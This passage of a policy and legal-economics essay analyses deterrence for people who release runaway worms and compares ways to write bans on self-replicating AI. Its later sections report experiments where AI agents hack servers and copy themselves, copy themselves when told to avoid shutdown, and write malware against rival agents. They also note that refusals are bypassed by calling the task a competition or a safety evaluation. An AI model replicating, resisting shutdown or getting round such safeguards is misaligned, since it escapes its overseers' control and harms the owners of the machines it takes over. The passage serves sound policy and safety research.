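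Attitudes to risk make the problem worse. In Becker's model, doubling the chance of punishment and doubling the penalty have the same effect on a person who is indifferent to risk. Judges commonly say that the chance matters more, and Becker showed that, in his model, this implies that offenders like taking risks. A small chance of a long sentence deters such a person less than a larger chance of a shorter one, even when the expected punishment is equal. The chance that a worm escapes is part of the overall chance of punishment, so for such a person, multiplying the sentence by twenty would not fully make up for dividing that chance by twenty.

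Becker also found that if offenders were indifferent to risk, a government could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few harshly. This would be poor policy for runaway programs, because it relies on people to multiply a small probability by a large penalty, and they misjudge the small probability.

Fines and damages have a further limit, which is what the defendant owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. Ideally, a person would choose the amount of care *x* that minimises

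x + r(x) H

where *x* is also the cost of that care, *r(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *H* is the harm. A person indifferent to risk whose assets *A* are smaller than *H* minimises *x* + *r(x)A* instead, and so takes too little care. If the assets are small enough, that person takes none.

Shavell found that an author's limited assets weaken the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose an escaped worm would do $10 million of damage, and $50,000 of effort would cut the chance of escape from 10 percent to 5 percent. The effort is worthwhile for society because it prevents $500,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability, an author who takes care still pays if the worm escapes, so care saves only 5 percent of the author's assets on average. That is worth $50,000 only to someone who owns at least $1 million. Under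 a negligence rule, an author who takes proper care pays nothing even if the worm escapes. Care then saves an average of 10 percent of the author's assets, so someone with $500,000 would take it.

Few students have either amount. Large AI companies have far more, so Ohm's proposal of strict liability suits them better than it suits someone like Morris, at least for harms they could afford to pay for. But both rules depend on how the person or company estimates the risk, so a company that believes its test is offline expects to pay nothing under either.

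Prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, gives this as a main reason for using it, since the fine needed to deter some offenders would exceed everything they own. But an author who believes a worm is unlikely to escape will discount a prison sentence for that escape just as heavily as a fine.

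### Punishing the release or the test

If the law punishes releasing a worm, or running it without adequate containment, the author faces the penalty whether or not anything goes wrong. The expected penalty is then *p* × *S*, the chance of being caught times the sentence, and no longer depends on the chance of escape. With a 0.5 chance of being caught, a one-year sentence gives an expected penalty of half a year, the same as a five-year sentence that applies only if the worm escapes, when the true probability of escape is one in five.

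The table compares four possible penalties, assuming for now that the chance of being caught is always 0.5.

| Penalty | Felt threat if the author believes q = 0.2 | Felt threat if the author believes q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, only after an escape | 0.5 years | 0.025 years |
| 20 years, only after an escape | 2 years | 0.1 years |
| 1 year for the release or test | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
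| 2 years for the release or test, plus 3 after an escape | 1.3 years | 1.015 years |

Even in the last row, where much of the sentence depends on the outcome, overconfidence reduces the felt threat by about a fifth rather than 95 percent.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, makes a similar comparison using money. In the example, an act gains someone 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 in harm. If the person pays only after harm occurs, the threat works only on someone with assets of at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 equals the gain of 50. If the person is certain to pay a penalty of 100 for the act itself, the threat works on anyone with assets of at least 50. The example assumes that everyone knows the probability of harm, so it shows that penalties for acts have an advantage even when people are not overconfident.

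Timing also depends on who knows more about the danger. Shavell prefers penalties for harm when the government understands an activity less well than the people doing it, because the harm is evidence that the activity was dangerous. If the government knows more, he prefers that it intervene earlier. In his example, the government knows that an insecticide causes cancer, but its users do not. Threatening to punish them for causing cancer would hardly affect them, and the government could do better by banning the insecticide or telling people about the danger.

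An inexperienced worm author is in a similar position to the insecticide's users. Security researchers have known since 1988 that limiters fail, and a short public explanation of why might prevent more damage than longer prison sentences would. AI companies are different because they usually know more about their own models than any regulator does. Shavell's argument would support making them pay for the harm they cause, although the 2026 incidents show that a company can be badly wrong about its own test environment.

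The assumption that the chance of being caught stays at 0.5 is too generous to conduct offences. A worm that shuts down thousands of machines attracts investigators, whereas few people will notice one that stays on its author's test network. If *p₁* is the chance of being caught after an escape and *p₀* is the chance when nothing escapes, the felt threat from a conduct offence is

S × [q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀]

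If the penalty is again one year, *p₁* is 0.5, and the police discover only one harmless test in fifty, an author who puts *q* at 0.01 feels a threat of about 0.025 years, the same nine days as before. The threat is small because the author expects nothing to escape and so nobody to look. If inspectors discovered a quarter of badly contained tests, it would rise to about three months.

Rewriting the offence to cover dangerous acts that do no harm therefore helps only if somebody can find out about those acts. Detecting them is close to impossible for a student with a laptop without intrusive surveillance. A company has logs, contracts with testing firms and hundreds of employees who might report a problem, so an inspector could ask, before anything went wrong, how it had checked that a test was offline. Neither the rewritten offence nor one that requires harm does much against state hackers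 such as those behind NotPetya, because they are very unlikely to be arrested.

### Luck and the size of the sentence

If the law punishes people only when their worms escape, two people who take the same risk can also receive very different sentences. Kadish (1994), in *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw*, attacks the practice of punishing people less, or not at all, when the harm they intended or risked happens not to occur. He finds it rationally unsupportable, although almost every Western legal system accepts it. He notes that negligent and reckless people often go unpunished when, by luck, no harm results.

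The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses. The law treats Dee as a murderer and gives Dum a much shorter sentence, though they were equally wicked and equally dangerous. Lewis argues that deterrence can't explain the difference because "attempters make no separate choice about whether to succeed", so the only way to prevent successful attempts is to prevent attempts.

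This applies even more strongly to a runaway worm, because Dee wanted his bullet to hit, while Morris did not want machines to crash. If two students released the same program on different networks, and one network had few vulnerable machines, only the student who used the other network would be responsible for any damage.

Lewis then offers a partial defence of the practice. He describes a penal lottery, in which the court sentences each attempted murderer to draw a straw and executes those who draw a short one. A man who exposed his victim to an 80 percent risk of death would face an 80 percent risk himself. Lewis gradually replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and finally with the crime itself, so that the criminal loses the lottery if the victim dies. On this view, the law already punishes Dee and Dum alike, by exposing each to the risk he imposed on someone else. Lewis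 doubts that such a lottery is just, but admits that he cannot explain why it isn't.

One supposed advantage of Lewis's lottery weakens deterrence. He notes that when the crime itself settles the punishment, the risk of punishment matches the risk of harm however one measures them, including by the criminal's own belief. A worm author who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of damage therefore expects a 1 percent chance of losing the lottery. That may be fair, since the threat is proportionate to the danger the author believed they were creating. But it also means that the threat is weakest for people who wrongly believe their worm is safe, and they most need a warning.

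The economic argument for punishing failed attempts leads to a similar conclusion. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing them increases deterrence because it makes an offender more likely to receive some punishment. His 1985 article argues that deterrence theory gives no reason for the criminal law's practice of punishing attempts less severely than acts that cause harm.

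One reason to tie part of a worm author's sentence to the damage is that the author still has choices to make after releasing the worm, such as whether to warn anyone. If the offence is complete at release and the sentence is fixed, stopping the worm gains the author nothing in court. A penalty that increases with the damage gives the author a reason to act quickly.

That incentive has to be large, because coming forward makes an arrest more likely. Suppose an author facing five years in prison has a 10 percent chance of being caught if he stays silent and a 50 percent chance if he sends out a useful warning. His expected time in prison if he stays silent is half a year. Sending the warning lowers that only if it reduces his sentence to less than one year. This kind of calculation is plausible, since Sudduth posted his warning about the Morris worm anonymously because he didn't want to answer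 questions.

### Making people stop and think

The calculations so far treat the author's estimate of *q* as fixed. In a later essay on negligence, Hart suggested that a threat of punishment can also change how carefully people think. He argued that a person who says "I just didn't think" could sometimes have done otherwise. Most people can stop and look before they act, and the prospect of punishment may prompt them to do so.

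Hart gives the example of a workman mending a roof in a busy town who throws materials into the street without checking whether anyone is below. Hart would decide whether to punish him by asking whether he failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, and whether he was capable of taking them. The second question distinguishes this test from strict liability, because it excuses someone who was incapable of taking those precautions.

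On this account, the threat works by moving *q* closer to its true value. Someone who knows that a court will ask how they tested a limiter may test it more thoroughly and discover that it fails. Hart's argument implies that the law has some influence over mistakes as well as decisions, whereas Bentham's list of useless punishments seemed to rule out influence over mistakes.

How much the threat of punishment can influence an author depends on whether the author can tell what to check. The workman only has to look down, but Morris could not simply check how often other copies would contact each machine. The AI tests are closer to the workman's case, because it is simple to check whether a computer can reach the Internet. A rule requiring that check would probably have done more than a general warning to be careful, since both Anthropic and Irregular believed they already knew the answer.

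### What studies of other crimes suggest

There is very little direct evidence about worms, and most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crimes that people commit deliberately.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence in 2013, and the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises his conclusions for lawmakers. Severe penalties do little to deter people who think they are unlikely to be caught, and police deter crime when they make capture seem more certain. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin concluded more precisely that the certainty of being apprehended deters crime, rather than the severity of what follows. Studies consistently find less crime where there are more police on the streets, which supports his conclusion.

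This evidence is a good reason to doubt that longer sentences would have prevented runaway worms. But people may not respond to the risk that a worm will escape their control as they do to the risk of arrest. Lewis raised this doubt about his penal lottery, arguing that a criminal may see avoiding arrest as a game of skill and that an equal risk in a game of pure chance might deter him much more. Worm authors probably see preventing escape as partly a matter of skill too, because they wrote the limiter themselves. If so, they may be as overconfident about their code as burglars are about avoiding the police.

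People also judge the chance of punishment badly. *Arrested Development* cites four studies, published between 2005 and 2014, that found no link between the actual risk of punishment and what individuals believed the risk to be. If people don't notice changes in how often the police arrest offenders, they could also miss a new offence of careless testing. This is a smaller problem for companies, whose lawyers keep track of new offences, than for students.

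The closest legal parallel to Morris's conviction is the felony-murder rule, which many American states apply. A person who causes a death while committing a serious crime such as robbery can be guilty of murder even if the death was an accident. The rule is meant to make robbers more careful or dissuade them from robbing anyone. Law professor Anup Malani tested this with FBI crime data in a 2007 working paper, *Does the Felony-Murder Rule Deter?*, and found little effect on the number of felonies or deaths during them.

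The *p* × *q* × *S* model predicts this result, because the penalty is enormous but hardly any robber expects to kill somebody by accident. The result is not conclusive, since states that keep the rule may differ from others in ways that also affect crime. A penalty for accidental damage might influence worm authors somewhat more than robbers, because worm authors have days or weeks to consider the risk, while robbers make many of their decisions in seconds.

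Evidence from drink-driving laws better supports punishing the dangerous act. Most drunk drivers get home without a crash, so a law that punished only crashes would leave them free to assume they would not have one. The police instead stop and test drivers who have hurt nobody. Benjamin Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, studied breath-test results from Washington State, where penalties begin at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent and become harsher at 0.15. Drivers just above and just below a threshold are very similar, so a difference in their later behavior is probably due to the punishment. Hansen found that being over the lower threshold reduced repeat drunk driving by up to 2 percentage points, or about 17 percent. Being over the higher one reduced it by a further percentage point, or about 9 percent.

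Harsher penalties did have some effect here, which qualifies the general finding that severity matters little. But everyone Hansen studied had already been stopped and tested, so his results show how punishment affects people who have experienced it, and most worm authors become known for a single worm. There is also no equivalent of a breath test for software on a private computer. The drink-driving comparison therefore fits a lone author much less well than a company that runs thousands of tests a year and that an inspector could visit repeatedly.

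### When unpredictability is itself a warning

The argument so far assumes that authors underestimate the risk. A defender of heavy penalties for damage could reply that an author who knows how hard worms are to predict has an extra reason not to release one, since someone who cannot estimate *q* should not act as if it were 0.01.

A little doubt about the limiter makes a large difference. Suppose the author thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the limiter works as designed, leaving a 1 percent risk of escape, and a 10 percent chance that the design is flawed, making the risk 50 percent. The combined risk is 5.9 percent, and the felt threat from the five-year penalty rises from nine days to about 54.

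Exponential growth strengthens the reply. In the earlier example based on Code Red, an author who considers all three growth rates equally likely should expect an average of about 43,000 infections after eight hours, nearly fifteen times the number at the lowest rate. If the penalty increases with the damage, an author who does this calculation should be much more worried than one who considers only the most likely rate.

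This is a good argument about what a sensible author would do, and it supports publicising cases like Morris's, but it is weaker as a description of what authors actually do. Someone who writes a limiter has usually thought about the danger and believes they have dealt with it. Morris's reinfection check seems to have given him the confidence to release the worm.

Other virus writers have cared less about the damage. The student note *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated* describes an editor's interviews with several who said that they did it for the thrill and to get their names known, and that any damage was "just too bad". Such people may judge the risk of spread quite accurately, so they would not discount a penalty for damage much on that account, but their belief that nobody will catch them weakens its effect. The note also says that most North American virus-writing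 groups consisted of boys aged nine to sixteen, who altered other people's programs because they could not write complex ones themselves. They would have had difficulty predicting what their versions would do, and the threat of adult prison sentences was unlikely to deter them much.

The reply works best for companies. A company can hire people to question its safeguards, and after the 2026 incidents it has good reason to distrust any claim that a test is isolated. But a company that takes the uncertainty seriously will also want to know what the law requires of it, and it can learn very little about that from a penalty that applies only after a disaster.

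### The cost to security research

A law against writing, keeping or running self-spreading programs would cover many people who defend against them, such as the MIT group that ran parts of the Morris worm in a test set-up, and Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry. An offence broad enough to cover every dangerous test could have discouraged both.

Researchers are easier to deter than criminals. A ransomware gang may expect millions of dollars, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw may gain only a salary or professional credit, and most of the benefit of the work goes to strangers. A 5 percent chance of a one-year sentence is an expected punishment of about 18 days. That is trivial compared with a large ransom, but enough to make a researcher choose a different project. Broad offences can therefore reduce useful work by more than they reduce crime.

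Some research does help attackers. WannaCry's authors probably copied part of the exploit that RiskSense had published for legal testing. The student note describes an earlier dispute over the same problem. Kim Clancy, a security administrator, made virus code publicly available on a computer bulletin board she ran for the US Treasury's Bureau of the Public Debt. She argued that people had a right to information that would help them fight viruses, but her superiors made her remove the code. Clancy had already taken out the parts that let the viruses copy themselves, so the files were of little use to a beginner. A ban on distributing virus code might still have covered her unless it was limited to code that could spread.

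Congress has already had to narrow one broad offence of this kind. Under the 1994 version of the CFAA, prosecutors could arguably have charged an office worker with reckless damage for copying a file from a floppy disk without scanning it for viruses. In 1996 Congress limited that offence to intruders, which protected the office worker but is also one reason a careless test by an authorised researcher now falls outside the Act.

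Britain's offence of making hacking tools avoids much of this problem because it depends on what the maker intended. It mostly spares honest researchers, including those who are dangerously careless. An offence aimed at carelessness has to define the required precautions instead. For a program that can spread or break into computers by itself, these might include checking that the test machines cannot reach outside systems, and having a way to stop the program that does not rely on the program itself. A researcher who took the listed precautions would commit no crime even if the program escaped. Shavell's comparison of liability rules suggests that this protection would also strengthen the incentive to take care, because precautions would remove the risk of punishment rather than just reduce it.

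A fixed list of required precautions would become outdated, and some researchers would do only what it required. The penalties should probably be modest, since the offence would cover people who had neither caused nor intended harm. A fine, or a ban on further tests until an inspector had approved the containment, would be enough to make most laboratories check their network connections. Long prison sentences would deter them little more, and would give researchers a strong reason to hide an escape that they could still have stopped by asking for help.

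## Bans on self-replicating AI: which act they would punish

A rule that only requires precautions lets people build a program that copies itself, as long as they contain it. Several proposals for AI would go further and impose a replication ban, which forbids AI systems to copy themselves or forbids people to build or run systems that do. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so a ban can deter only if it prohibits something a person does.

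To copy itself, an AI agent has to transfer its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to another computer and run them there. The copy also needs the harness, the software that lets the model run commands and use tools. If the agent has no permission to use the other computer, it must break in first.

### What the proposals forbid

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the best-known wording of such a ban in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless a person explicitly approves and helps. The words "be able to" prohibit the ability itself, so a system could breach the ban without ever making a copy. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems comply, and a later statement,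 IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that they must show this to their national authorities.

Other descriptions of this red line change its meaning. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do, so a system would breach it only by copying itself. FAR.AI's account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes a ban on developing systems that can replicate. A company that developed such a system but kept it contained would break FAR.AI's version but not the Forum's.

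The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent people, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It gives examples without endorsing any particular one. One would ban developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without a person's explicit permission. Another would ban systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of them. Read literally, the second ban would cover every model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies.

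Both documents make an exception for human approval, which could cause problems in court because a criminal who orders an AI agent to spread has explicitly authorised it. The IDAIS wording partly avoids this because its exception also requires human assistance, which a worm that spreads by itself does not have. A clearer rule would require permission from the owner of each computer that receives a copy.

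The campaign group ControlAI proposes broader bans in *A Narrow Path*, its plan to protect humanity from extinction by AI for at least 20 years. The plan would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can break out of the environment they run in. The second ban would cover most dangerous replicators before they made a copy. It would probably also cover the models that broke into outside systems during the 2026 tests, whether or not they could copy themselves.

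Legislators have concentrated on self-improvement and superintelligence. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned a bill with criminal penalties that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills against superintelligence in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the American bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

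Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention replication. It defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. An agent's ability to copy itself to avoid being switched off would seem to be one of these capabilities.

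| Proposal | Who is bound | What counts as a breach | Whether intention matters | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | Governments, which would regulate developers | A system being able to copy itself without human approval and assistance | No | No criminal penalty; countries with weak rules could lose access to global markets |
| Example in the Global Call, 2025 | States by treaty, then developers | Developing or deploying a system able to copy itself without authorisation | Left to each state | "Severe penalties", left to each state |
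| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Any person or organisation | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Probably, since the penalties are for people who attempt to violate the ban | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for organisations |

Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an AI developer, unlike someone who builds a nuclear weapon, may not know what they have built until they test it. In American law an attempt usually requires intent, which would protect a developer who honestly believed that a model fell below the legal threshold.

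### What current laws require

The laws already passed mostly regulate how companies manage risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading AI developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks (Halstead and Righetti, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, 2026). Under the California law, which took effect in January 2026, a model evading its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

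California also requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. If a model copied itself onto a thousand servers but injured nobody, its developer might not have to report it as a loss of control. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and fines will run up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

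The European Union's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that its rules on the most capable models should address. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. The Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission could fine a developer for failing to assess or reduce the risk, even if no model had copied itself.

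### What AI systems have done in tests

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The team gave models a single instruction to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

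| Model | Runs in which it did not refuse | Success in those runs | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model copied itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

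The researchers had made the task easy by giving the agent the locations of servers that each had one simple flaw, no defences and enough computing power to run the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a business network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues accept that finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

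A group led from the University of Toronto tested a worm on a more varied network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They ran it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses built in. On average it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. The worm used a downloadable model to work out a new attack for each target, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. It ran the model on machines it had captured, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

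Both teams had told their systems to spread, so the results show an ability to replicate rather than a tendency to do so unasked. Fudan University's researchers in Shanghai came closer to testing that tendency. In some of their experiments, models that were told to avoid shutdown copied themselves without being told to copy. Air and colleagues cite another study, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under pressure from their assigned work. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although measured ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

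Anthropic produced a different kind of unrequested copying in 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers told three Claude agents, which did not know about one another, to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that within four hours the agents had written self-replicating malware to attack their rivals. A law that forbade only AI systems to copy themselves would miss this case, in which Claude created a worm that nobody asked for but made no copies of itself.

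In October, Anthropic warned that AI worms might soon run on household devices. Small models could already complete many of the steps of self-replication separately. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expected them to match the ability of GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. GLM-5.2, a larger model, could complete every step in their simplified tests. Critics objected that the controlling model in the experiments ran elsewhere and that the results did not show self-replication (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The objection applies to the claim about household devices, but the Palisade and Toronto experiments had already shown complete replication on more powerful machines.

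AI could also make worms more dangerous without copying itself. For GovAI, a research organisation, Halstead and Righetti asked about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop attacks as powerful as EternalBlue within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

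The sample was small, and Halstead and Righetti treat the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The survey also assumed by default that anyone could download the AI and use it without safeguards. A replication ban would do little to reduce the risk the survey describes, because the AI could help someone write an ordinary worm while running only on that person's computer.

### When a person releases an AI worm

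Someone who releases an AI worm to damage strangers' computers already commits a serious crime in the United States and Britain, so a ban would add little deterrence against releasing one. It could do more by making it a crime to build such a worm for that purpose, though Britain's law on hacking tools probably covers this already.

Who releases the worms matters more than the ban's exact wording. Halstead and Righetti point out that individual hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder and states took over. AI might let individuals do so again. Air and colleagues ran their smaller models on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. A student who rents one under his own name is much easier to arrest than a GRU officer, so the threat of prison could matter more for AI worms than it did for NotPetya.

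The student may also find it harder than Morris did to predict what the worm will do. Morris wrote every instruction in his worm, but a program that devises new attacks as it runs could find a route its author never considered. A speed limit or list of forbidden targets would also be less reliable if it depended on the model following an instruction.

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. At one doubling every three days, the worm would take a month to spread from one device to a thousand. Its author would have far longer to reconsider than Slammer's did, which strengthens the case for a lighter sentence for someone who raises the alarm. But a warning would help only if the owners of televisions and ovens could act on it.

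### When a developer's system copies itself unasked

A developer whose agent replicates without instructions may never have considered that it could. A penalty that applies only after the agent copies itself would then seem remote, for the same reason that a penalty for an escaped worm does. But the developer did decide, for example, to give the agent access to its own weights, to connect it to outside machines and how closely to watch it. A ban could influence those decisions if it set requirements for them.

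A rule about access to weights would be fairly easy to follow. Palisade's Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves, however skilled they were, because they used their models remotely and had no access to the weights. A developer can set up its internal work the same way, so that an agent can send requests to a model but cannot read the files that contain it. This would not stop an agent from downloading a different model or writing an ordinary worm, as Anthropic's three agents did.

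### When strangers make a released model replicate

When somebody uses a downloadable model to build a worm, the builder and the company that published the model have made separate decisions. The builder is in the same position as anyone else who releases an AI worm. The company cannot take back the weights once it has published them, so a ban can influence it only before publication.

When the company releases a model, it may not know whether the model can replicate. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated small models because they tested them without enough supporting information, which a better harness (the software around the model) can supply. A model could pass every test on the day of its release and become able to replicate a year later, after other people had improved its harness.

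Training a model to refuse offers limited protection. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs in Palisade's first test, but the researchers found that describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could get around refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also remove that training.

Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about two alternatives to unrestricted release: keeping models on the company's own servers with safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought either would reduce the risk, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough.

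### Four ways to write the offence

A legislature could punish the copying itself, building or releasing a system for a prohibited purpose, making a system that can replicate, or running one without required precautions. The table shows what each offence would require.

| What the law forbids | What a developer must know to be guilty | What an inspector can check before harm |
|---|---|---|
| A system copying itself | Nothing under strict liability; under recklessness, that copying was a substantial risk | Logs showing copies that have not yet done damage |
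| Building or releasing a system in order to spread it without permission | The developer's own purpose | Plans, messages and instructions, if investigators have grounds to look |
| Making a system able to copy itself | What the system can do, or could do with foreseeable changes | Results of capability tests |
| Running a capable system without set precautions | That the system is one the rule covers and that a precaution is missing | Network connections, monitoring and ways to stop the system |

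#### Forbidding the copy

A ban on copying targets the event that people fear and is easy to state, but the banned act is harder to define. Agents routinely start other agents to do part of a job, as Palisade's Qwen agents did during the experiments, and companies move model weights between servers every day. A ban would need to distinguish unauthorised copies from this ordinary work, and a list of approved machines could do that reasonably well.

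The more serious objection is that punishment comes too late, and a developer who trusts the system thinks it unlikely. Defenders of the rule could reply that copying can be an early warning. A regulator could fine a company whose agent copied itself to an unapproved machine inside the company's own network, even though the agent had harmed nobody. That would catch some failures while they were still small, but it would also discourage the company from looking for copies unless it could report them without penalty.

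#### Forbidding the purpose

An offence that requires purpose fits someone who deliberately releases an AI worm, and it justifies a long sentence better than the alternatives because purpose is the most blameworthy state of mind. But Palisade and the Toronto group also built systems meant to replicate, so the offence would cover their research unless it applied only to copying onto other people's computers without permission.

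A purpose-based offence would not cover the developer whose agent replicates without being told to, or the company that publishes a dangerous model for honest reasons. Neither wanted the harm, which is a fair argument against sending them to prison, but leaving them out gives them no new reason to take care. An inspector could also do little to enforce the offence before a release, since a legitimate research project and a criminal one might use the same code.

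#### Forbidding the ability

The IDAIS statement and the Global Call's example both favour a ban on the ability to self-replicate. The advantage is that a regulator can test for this ability before anything escapes. Black, Stickland and colleagues created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the separate skills a model would need, including obtaining computing power and continuing to run on it for long periods. They found that the models they tested in 2025 were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

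Such tests can show that a model has the ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks it. If a model succeeds with probability *r* in each independent run, the chance that it fails in all of *n* runs is

(1 − r)^n

If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper limit on its success rate *r* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs in which it did not refuse Palisade's task, so its success rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to that task and harness.

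The law would also have to define "able". GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it cooperated, but in only 15 percent of all its runs. Counting refusals as inability would give developers credit for refusals that users can sometimes talk the model out of. A regulator could set a standard test and a threshold score, much as drink-driving laws set a blood-alcohol limit. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would know what it was.

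Many widely used models might already be over that line. Every model that completed Palisade's task was publicly available in some form, and the task mostly requires ordinary programming, system administration and hacking skills. GLM-5.2, which managed every step in Anthropic's simplified tests, comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed the Global Call. Supporters of a pause, including Sanders and Casar, might answer that they want to halt the development of such models. But a legislature that wanted to stop only replication would struggle to do so without banning much else.

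Companies have moved away from using a model's ability to replicate autonomously as a limit. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally listed this ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, and that the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. These decisions suggest that developers would resist a legal ban on the ability. They do not show that the risk is small, since both came as models were getting better at replicating.

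#### Forbidding a run without precautions

A rule requiring precautions would depend least on what a developer foresaw. Prosecutors would have to show only that the developer ran a system covered by the rule and left out a required step, not that anyone expected the system to copy itself. Capability tests could determine which systems the rule covered. A developer whose system scored high would have to take the precautions, but would not face a criminal charge for the score itself.

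The Toronto experiment shows that such duties are practical, at least for researchers. The team confined its worm to a virtual network, enforced the network's limits from outside the worm's machines, built further limits into the worm, and restricted who could see the code. An inspector could have checked the network's limits and the access list before the first run.

Precautions can fail, as they did in the 2026 tests, and a company that took every precaution on the list might escape punishment for a serious accident. The law can reduce this problem by requiring someone outside the team to test whether the system can reach other machines, instead of accepting the company's belief that it can't. Current American laws let each developer write the plan it must follow. Plans can therefore change with the technology, but a company can also leave out the check it most needs.

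Such precautions do nothing about a published model that strangers run on their own computers. A ban would have to treat publishing such a model as running it without containment. Before publication, the developer would need to test the model with its refusals removed and with the best harness available, and keep the weights private if it scored above the limit. Critics would reasonably object that this would end the open release of the most capable models, which defenders and independent researchers also use. Giving vetted researchers access would preserve some of that use, but a company or regulator would have to decide who qualifies.

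A national law would also reach only developers that the country's courts can punish. Alibaba, a Chinese company, makes the Qwen models, and an American or British ban could not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The Global Call's organisers want a treaty partly to stop companies from moving to countries with looser rules. A treaty could influence what developers in the participating countries publish next, but it would be too late to affect the models Palisade tested.
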